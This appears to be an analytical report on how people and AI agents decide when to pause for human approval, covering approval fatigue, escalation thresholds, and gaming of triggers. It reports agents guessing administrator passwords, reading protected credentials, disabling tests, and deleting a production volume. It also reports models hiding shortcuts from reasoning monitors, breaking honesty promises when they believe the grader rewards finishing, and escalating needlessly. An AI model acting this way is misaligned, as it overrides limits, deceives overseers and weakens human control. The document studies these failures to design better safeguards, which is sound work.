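Users can also exercise upward discretion by watching an agent work and interrupting it without waiting for a prompt, and they do this more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions.

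Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the run. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions arises because people who have turned off approval prompts can object to an action only by interrupting, while new users can decline the prompt. New and experienced users may also differ in other ways, since people who distrust the agent may never reach 750 sessions.

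People's stated reasons suggest that most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may be good at noticing that an agent is going the wrong way but still miss a destructive command, such as one that deletes a database.

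People can't interrupt a run they aren't watching. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it running until 5 a.m.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also makes people worse at it over time. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they have to step in.

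Their position paper reports no new experiments, and much of the evidence it cites concerns general AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session could be ordinary tiredness, which would go away after a night's sleep. Dissanayake and colleagues' results do support one step of the argument. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no visible difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but if people catch errors because of their skill at the underlying task, they would catch fewer as that skill faded.

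Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using approval records to train agents. If tired people approve anything that reads smoothly, an agent trained to win approvals may learn to write smooth summaries that nobody questions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, similarly warn that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This is a problem for designs like AutoResearchClaw, which pauses less often at stages where the researcher nearly always approves, because it would also pause less often for a researcher who approves without reading.

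### Do rarer, larger decisions get better judgment?

If people answer an agent's requests badly because they get too many, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and about bigger decisions. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan usually comes at the start, while the user is still thinking about the task, and is written in ordinary language.

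But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so we can conclude from the 39% that people engage with plans, but not that they notice dangers in them. To test whether they do, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Yan's study is a more direct test of asking users less often, and the results are discouraging. One group of participants was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

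| | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions approved when asked | Overstepping actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed first | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Showing people fewer prompts did not lead them to refuse more often, and the people who had written their own rules approved the most. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Perhaps a prompt triggered by one's own rule feels like a formality, though Yan's data can't show this.

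The comparison has three limitations. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust anyone, so asking less often could do little to reduce fatigue. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. And people who set a category to "never" saw no prompts for it, so the approval figures overrepresent more permissive people. This selection can't explain the last column, though, because that column also counts the automatic blocks.

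Larger decisions are harder to review because there is more to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a complete function, could test it as much as they liked, and knew that the automatic checks covered only basic behaviour, yet they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others. Time spent was therefore a much better sign of a good review than confidence.

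Approving a plan also can't prevent the agent from departing from it. In a preliminary study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action performed. In one case, the listed action was clicking July 4th as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9th. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants in the main study preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming only at the end. At PocketOS, a plan for the routine staging task would have looked harmless, because the agent only decided to delete a volume after it ran into the credential mismatch.

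Plan approval would therefore need to be paired with a gate that stops the agent when it does something consequential that the plan didn't mention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted a check-in whenever it departed from the original plan.

Feedback might improve reviews of any size. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and participants' confidence hardly changed, but the result suggests that people can learn to check better once they find out what they missed.

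Supervisors of real agents could get that feedback from drills with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, hand over to another reviewer or get more training. A company could test its own engineers much as Anthropic tested its paid testers, by occasionally changing the text of a prompt and then telling the engineers whether they caught the change.

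## Can the agent itself judge when to call a human?

An engineer may approve a destructive command when tired and can't interrupt one while asleep. The agent processes every step of the run and can easily stop before any of them. Letting it decide when to call a human would therefore be the easiest safeguard to use, if its judgment were reliable. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have asked about the credential mismatch instead of looking for a token.

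To use this discretion well, an agent needs a good estimate of its chance of being right and a threshold that reflects the harm from errors and the burden of reviews. Models are much better at applying a threshold than at making the estimate.

### The threshold a model comes with

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions for which there were records of what people did. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set of decisions, moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, served as a side check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

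The model also received a hint about how reliable its prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and over 100% for two others, which would escalate most decisions even if they were certain to be right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

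Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error is about as bad as two reviews, and 91% if it is as bad as 11. Neither figure is a mistake, because the models hadn't yet been told how bad an error was compared with a review. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would change the weight its escalation policy gives to an error, relative to a review, about fivefold without anyone deciding to.

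The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's new escalation rate to estimate the accuracy its behavior implied. This implied accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation, or 66%. The method is indirect, and some of the escalation curves behind it were erratic. Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for loans and up to 27 points too high for comments.

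### Correct arithmetic with an invented number

Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju restored the hint about accuracy and told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate whenever their accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
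| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

They also trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model was almost perfect, even on the film choices, which were not in its training examples.

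Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates how well it judged, because for most of the test's six cost ratios, any figure in that range leads to the same answer. For example, the model should act if an error costs twice as much as a review, and escalate if it costs ten times as much. The exact accuracy matters most when an error costs four times as much, and there the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, not much better than flipping a coin.

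So training taught the model to follow a rule but not to judge its own accuracy. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same pattern in an earlier generation of models. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made more money, mainly by declining more contracts overall, but they hardly improved at predicting which ones they could complete.

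### Does an agent know how a run is going?

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 hard programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely each solution was to be right. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. A developer who knows this can read an average estimate of 77% as 22%.

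The translation doesn't help if the model gives the same estimate to good and bad work. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Such a model's translated estimates would nearly all be close to its average success rate, so any threshold would make it escalate almost everything or almost nothing.

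Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating made its estimates more realistic. But GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for bad solutions and 8 for good ones, but with so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Estimates made during a run were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, from an average of 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A trigger that paused the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped nearly every run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that early signs of uncertainty did not predict failure in agents doing long research tasks. Those agents often changed their line of search, so an early doubt may have concerned one they later dropped.

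Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence $c$ at every step and rewarded it according to how the whole task turned out. The main part of the reward was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

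which is highest when the model states exactly $p$. In a simulated household, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Its predictions are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a human from the start than for deciding when to pause a run.

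### When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

An agent doesn't have to decide at once, because another step may show whether it is on the right track. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal stopping problem. In his version a small model hands over to a stronger one, but the same reasoning applies if the helper is a person. Let $B_t$ be the agent's estimated chance of success at step $t$, $q$ the chance that the helper gets it right, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong result, and $\kappa$ the cost of each of the $T-t$ steps that remain. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the agent should hand over when

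$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

With a perfect helper and free steps, this reduces to the familiar cost rule.

This simple rule hands over too early because it ignores what the next step might reveal. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The best policy compares handing over now with the expected loss from observing one more step. Shaikh proves that this policy also uses a threshold on $B_t$, which can change during the run, provided the signals at different steps are independent once the outcome is fixed. In the simulation, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, because waiting carried almost no penalty and brought in new evidence, and then jumped to 75%.

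An agent with real tools can wait to call a human with little harm only until it does something that nobody can undo. Each irreversible action should therefore count as a last step and get the high threshold, wherever it comes in the run.

Everything depends on how good $B_t$ is. Shaikh shows that, at the simple rule's threshold, the extra cost of using an estimate $\hat{B}_t$ instead of the true chance is at most

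$$L \times \text{the average of } |B_t - \hat{B}_t|.$$

Suppose an error is as bad as 20 reviews and the agent's estimates of its own success are off by 10 percentage points on average. The extra loss could then be as much as two reviews per decision, whereas asking a perfectly reliable human every time would waste at most one. The guaranteed limit on the extra loss falls below one review only if the average gap is below 5 points. For an outage as bad as 900 reviews, the gap would have to be below about 0.1 points, and no published estimate of an agent's own success comes anywhere near that precision. Actual losses can be far smaller than the limit, as they were in one of Shaikh's simulations.

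The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the agent handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%.

Shaikh also tried a simplified version on 257 real programming tasks, estimating success from the probabilities the small model assigned to its own words. The small model alone solved 62.3%. When it handed over 37% of the tasks, typically less than a third of the way through, the pair solved 74.7% with about the same amount of generated text. This is useful when a mistake means only a failed exercise, but it is little evidence of how the method would work for actions that do lasting damage.

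### Noticing that something is missing

Even a very capable agent can also need a human because its instructions are incomplete. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and hid three to five "blockers" in nearly every one. Some blockers are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Most appear only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the description alone.

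The agent can ask a simulated human, which answers only questions that address a real blocker. Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with *Ask-F1*, the same F1 score that Modgil used for judges. It combines precision, the share of questions that address a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers the agent resolves.

The precision term prevents an agent from getting a high score by asking about everything. An agent that resolves four of five blockers scores 80% if it asks five questions but 14.5% if it asks 50.

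However, Ask-F1 doesn't weigh the burden of questions against the harm from errors. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four blockers scores 33%, more than twice as much as the agent that asks 50 questions. But if each missed blocker is as bad as 20 questions, the agent that asks 50 does more good. It prevents harm equal to 80 questions, for a net gain of 30, compared with 19 for the agent that asks one. Some penalty for asking too much is reasonable because of approval fatigue, but the right size depends on the job.

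In the original tests, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. OpenAI's models rarely asked, and confidently acted on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked vague questions on the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its database failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

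Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker, lost 0.1 for each that didn't, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it had found. Ignoring the final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of addressing a blocker. The model learned to ask more relevant questions, found more of the blockers, and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about, though each test used only 30 tasks.

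### Carrying on after the evidence says stop

Sometimes the evidence available to an agent is already enough to show that it should stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and broke the environment in various ways. In some runs, the agent had no permission to edit the source code, a problem only a human could fix. For each kind of fault, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would be enough to show that the agent couldn't fix it alone, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions.

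Agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and about a third of them continued to the 80-step limit. Some guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, all after they had sufficient evidence. This order is partly to be expected, since an agent has little reason to guess a password before something has refused it access, but the PocketOS incident followed the same pattern.

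The researchers gave the agent an extra tool for escalating to a human, told it to use the tool for faults it could not fix, and repeated the runs.

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe attempt after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

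Agents without the tool could already stop honestly by reporting that their work was unverified. An explicit statement that handing over was acceptable seems to be what helped. Chen and colleagues changed the tool and the instructions together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The tool made little difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which escalated in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help. The researchers then added a fixed rule to the harness that detected patterns of failed actions and reminded the agent to reconsider. On a separate set of tasks, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When an accepted escalation led to a repaired environment, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The rule had no clear effect on tasks without a fault. But it left the final decision to the agent, and more than half of the runs that needed help still ended without an escalation.

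A few agents handed over too soon. In runs where the fault cleared after two failed calls, ten agents with the escalation tool handed over without changing any code. Nine of these were GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Training can make an agent more willing to escalate without making it better at choosing when. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of decisions for robots, a small model no longer missed cases that needed a human after training, but the share of recoverable cases it handed over too early rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

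The escalation messages nearly always named the fault and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and checked. Based on ratings by the model that graded them, about a quarter of all messages would have left the recipient needing clarification on something important.

### What the newest models have changed

The HiL-Bench results from the spring are out of date. In December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original paper with 24%, has 38.3% on the leaderboard, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. Within the leaderboard, though, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6. Some of that gain may come from better programming skill, because the ranking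 appears to count completed tasks. It also doesn't show how many questions a model needed.

Current models also ask good questions when someone tells them to. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models incomplete requests based on 100 real freelance jobs and had them question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. These scores don't show whether the models would have asked without the instruction.

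Agents show much less sign of progress in recognising when finished work is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. Agents completed about 95% of requests that started from correct code, but ended only 51% of the chains with everything working. They usually declared a request done once their own tests passed. If those tests had missed a mistake, the agent built the next request on top of it.

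When asked to judge finished code, half of it correct, the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude models accepted most of the wrong code, and the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. The test was hard because the wrong examples were mistakes that an agent had already submitted as finished. But these are the mistakes an agent would have to call a human about, and it can't do that if it believes the work is right.

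Cuadron and Gupta tested a very simple outside signal. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct pieces of work lowered that share by at most two percentage points. Hidden tests supplied the signal in that experiment, and most companies would need a person or their own tests to supply it.

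The thresholds in *Act or Escalate?* were measured on older models, so a company would have to measure them again for a current one. Newer models still make both kinds of error. In *EmbodiSafety*, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely tried to recover by itself when it needed a human, but it called a human in 22.2% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself.

### What a fixed rule should take over

The company running the agent should set the threshold for calling a human, because it knows what an outage or a wasted review costs and the model lacks that information. Reasoning models can apply these costs fairly well when given them. They also need a figure for their accuracy from past results or outside tests, since their own estimates of it are unreliable.

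A rule can also decide when an agent has tried enough. The log shows repeated refusals and failed repairs, so the harness can count them without asking the agent how confident it is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. In the model, once an agent has finished everything it can do without the missing information, its best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. A rule that counts failures should allow a retry or two, or it will stop agents over faults that clear by themselves.

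The agent should remain free to ask a human when no rule requires it. A list of dangerous commands would not catch a user's failure to define "quick pit stops", but the best current models are fairly good at noticing such gaps. However, the agent may fail to ask if it is confidently wrong or has learned in training to avoid drawing attention to its actions, so its judgment should only add to the calls the rules require.

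The agent should not be allowed to decide for itself to skip a pause before a serious irreversible action. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the cost rule requires a pause unless the agent is more than 99.9% likely to be right, and nobody has shown that an agent can estimate its own reliability that precisely. The PocketOS agent had, by its own account, guessed wrong, and a rule that let it skip the pause when it was confident might well have allowed the deletion.

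## Can triggers be gamed, by people or by the agent?

A mandatory pause before deletions protects data only as long as deletions still trigger it. Because each pause delays the task, people who want it finished have a reason to adjust an action, or the record of it, so that the rule doesn't apply.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, and it applies to triggers that fire when a recorded value crosses a threshold. Suppose $c$ measures the time and trouble of responding to a trigger, and $k$ measures the effort and risk of getting caught for each unit by which someone understates the value. They gain by understating any value less than $c/k$ above the threshold, so recorded values become scarce just above the threshold and pile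 up just below it. A more burdensome response increases $c$, which tempts people to understate values that are further above the threshold.

In a well-known example, the government set England's emergency departments a four-hour target for admitting, transferring or discharging each patient, and departures bunched just before the deadline. The bunching alone doesn't show that patients suffered. It could come from doctors treating patients sooner, as the target intended, or from doctors moving patients to a ward only to meet the deadline, which just changes where they wait.

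### Rounded readings and altered limits

Vital signs could bunch in a similar way, because a nurse may avoid a call by recording a slightly more normal reading. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, examined 4.4 million sets of readings from Oxford's hospitals. They found that 15% of temperatures were recorded as 36.0 °C, compared with about 4% in a smooth distribution. They estimate that staff entered 36.0 instead of the true value for 11.3% of all temperatures, probably often without taking a temperature. The thermometer was separate from the other equipment, and the software did not check entries against it.

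This is poor record-keeping, but it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the trigger. On NEWS2, a temperature of 36.0°C scores one point and 36.1°C scores none, so anyone trying to keep the score down would have recorded a slightly higher temperature. Staff also recorded 36.0 much less often after an abnormal temperature (5.7%) than after a normal one (16.0%), which suggests they measured more carefully when they had a reason to. An invented reading can still hide a new fever.

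Rounding can also move a patient across a boundary unintentionally. Jackson and colleagues estimate that 22.5% of breathing rates were rounded to a multiple of two, most likely because staff counted breaths for 30 seconds and doubled the result. A patient who takes 21 breaths a minute would then be recorded as taking 20 or 22. On NEWS2, 20 scores nothing and 22 scores 2 points, so a total of 5 can become 3, and whether the patient gets an urgent review can depend on when the nurse started counting. The same pattern appears in *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children*, where about 79% of breathing rates recorded on admission to Kenyan hospitals ended in an even digit.

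Staff can also avoid a trigger by not measuring a vital sign. In Oxford, 8.1% of the sets of vital signs were missing a breathing rate and 9.4% were missing a temperature. These gaps were about equally common across patient groups, which is some evidence against deliberate avoidance. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the extra work after an abnormal reading may discourage staff from recording one, but they had no data on motives.

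In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) studied a chart used in Adelaide on which an abnormal reading required a call to a senior nurse, the patient's own team or the emergency team, depending on how extreme it was. Staff could openly change the threshold for a patient by writing on the chart that a certain reading did not require the usual call. Over 206 complete hospital stays, readings met the calling criteria 3,440 times, and staff had cancelled the required call in 30.8% of those cases. For the emergency team's criteria, the figure was 42.1%.

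Flabouris and colleagues suggest that alarm fatigue may partly explain why staff cancel calls, and report that cancellations rose closely with the number of triggers (a correlation of 0.91). This is weak evidence, because staff can cancel a call only when a trigger occurs. If they had cancelled a random 30% of calls, the two numbers would still have risen together. Staff also cancelled the highest proportion of calls under the emergency criteria, which were met least often.

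The readings that staff exempted suggest they were more likely adjusting for patients' conditions than simply trying to get fewer calls. Among the criteria for calling the patient's own team, they cancelled just over half of the calls for fast breathing and for a fast pulse, but only one of 30 for a high temperature. Chronic illness can keep breathing or pulse outside the normal range for years, while a fever usually means that something new has happened. Staff who only wanted fewer calls would have had just as much reason to cancel the ones for fever. Many of the patients were also near the end of life, and a third had an order not to resuscitate at some point in their stay.

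Gaming a trigger means changing the record while the danger stays the same. Raising the limit for a patient who always breathes fast is a reasonable adjustment, because the danger really is different, and it makes the trigger more accurate. Writing down a slower rate for that patient makes the trigger less accurate and misleads the next nurse. A system that forbids all adjustments may encourage people to falsify the record. The Danish nurses Langkjaer and colleagues interviewed felt they were breaking the protocol even when they checked patients more often than it required.

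### Allow-rules and bypassed checks

People who run agents can often change the trigger themselves. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, a setting that lets commands of a certain kind run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Many of these rules restrict almost nothing. Anthropic says 5% of users have a rule that allows any command, and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can also delete files. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with allow-rules, so the share of all users with a nearly unlimited rule could be about a half or about a quarter.

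25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Under the cost rule, much of this seems to be a reasonable response to too many prompts, even though it looks like gaming when the people who are supposed to answer the trigger switch it off. With the earlier figures of 2 dangerous commands in 1,000 and an error as bad as 900 reviews, it makes sense to prompt a perfect reviewer for every command. But a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, is worth asking only when a command has more than about a 0.8% chance of being dangerous. The average command has a 0.2% chance, so having that person review it isn't worth the time.

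If both dangerous commands are among 50 deletions, however, each deletion has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and even the weak reviewer should see every deletion. A sensible allow-rule would therefore let file searches and tests run but keep the prompt for deletions. A rule that allows every Python program removes useful prompts as well as useless ones.

It also lasts longer than the reason for it. In Adelaide, a change applied to one patient and stayed on a chart that the next nurse would read. By contrast, a programmer may write a broad allow-rule for a harmless project and forget about it by the time an agent has access to production data. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

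### What happens when training includes the trigger

An agent can learn to avoid a trigger without anyone planning it. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Agents sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. If developers penalize every shortcut a trigger detects, training discourages those shortcuts but still rewards the ones the trigger misses.

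Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts use a shortcut, and a trigger detects 70% of these. An undetected shortcut always earns the reward, and honest work earns it half the time. After each round of training, each behaviour becomes more common in proportion to the reward it earned. The table compares penalizing detected shortcuts with recording the trigger's alarms but not using them in training.

| | Shortcuts, trigger used in training | Alarms | Shortcuts, trigger kept out | Alarms |
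|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| After one round | 6% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| After two rounds | 12% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| After three rounds | 21% | 0% | 47% | 33% |

The agent takes fewer shortcuts in every round when the trigger is used in training than when it is kept out. But with the trigger in training, the alarms fall to zero and stay there even as shortcuts rise above their original level. If the trigger is kept out, the developers can see the problem and fix the faulty scoring. Real training is slower and less tidy than this, and undetected shortcuts would have no advantage if honest work always earned the reward.

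Developers often look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, because it tends to show what the model is about to do. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a general-purpose model that read another model's reasoning was very effective at spotting shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

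During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who counted only the terms would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

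Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the developers had removed the pressure on the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty probably caused the decline, although it is only one comparison between small runs. The decline was also partial, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

Some triggers are much harder for an agent to learn to avoid during training. If a hosting provider holds every deletion until a person confirms it, whichever tool sends the request, an agent can avoid the pause only by not deleting anything. A trigger based on the agent's written reasoning relies on a sign of harm, which can change while the harm stays the same. Developers should therefore attach triggers to the harmful act wherever they can.

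### Agents that respond to what the grader wants

The agent in the table's example doesn't need to know that anyone is checking. But a model can also learn to predict what its grader will reward and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

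*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the copies coding tasks that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

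| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke only 9% of its promises and would have looked trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, so the same problem could affect triggers. An agent might behave well where it expects a check and differently where it doesn't.

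The promise test used only one family of models without safety training, and in other coding tests the trend towards the grader varied in strength. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since they lowered the rate of broken promises in both early copies. But the researchers had first checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time.

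More training may not remove reward-seeking. If the model predicts what the grader will reward, it gets a high score and training has nothing to penalize. If it makes a mistake and is penalized, it may learn only that the grader is stricter in this setting.

### Ways to make a trigger harder to game

Developers can monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning and the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) at the same time. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. As when a trigger is paired with a watcher, extra signals help only if they catch episodes that the others miss, and each one adds false alarms.

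Some signals will also weaken even if nobody trains against them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve. Better base models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measurements of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they are a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone.

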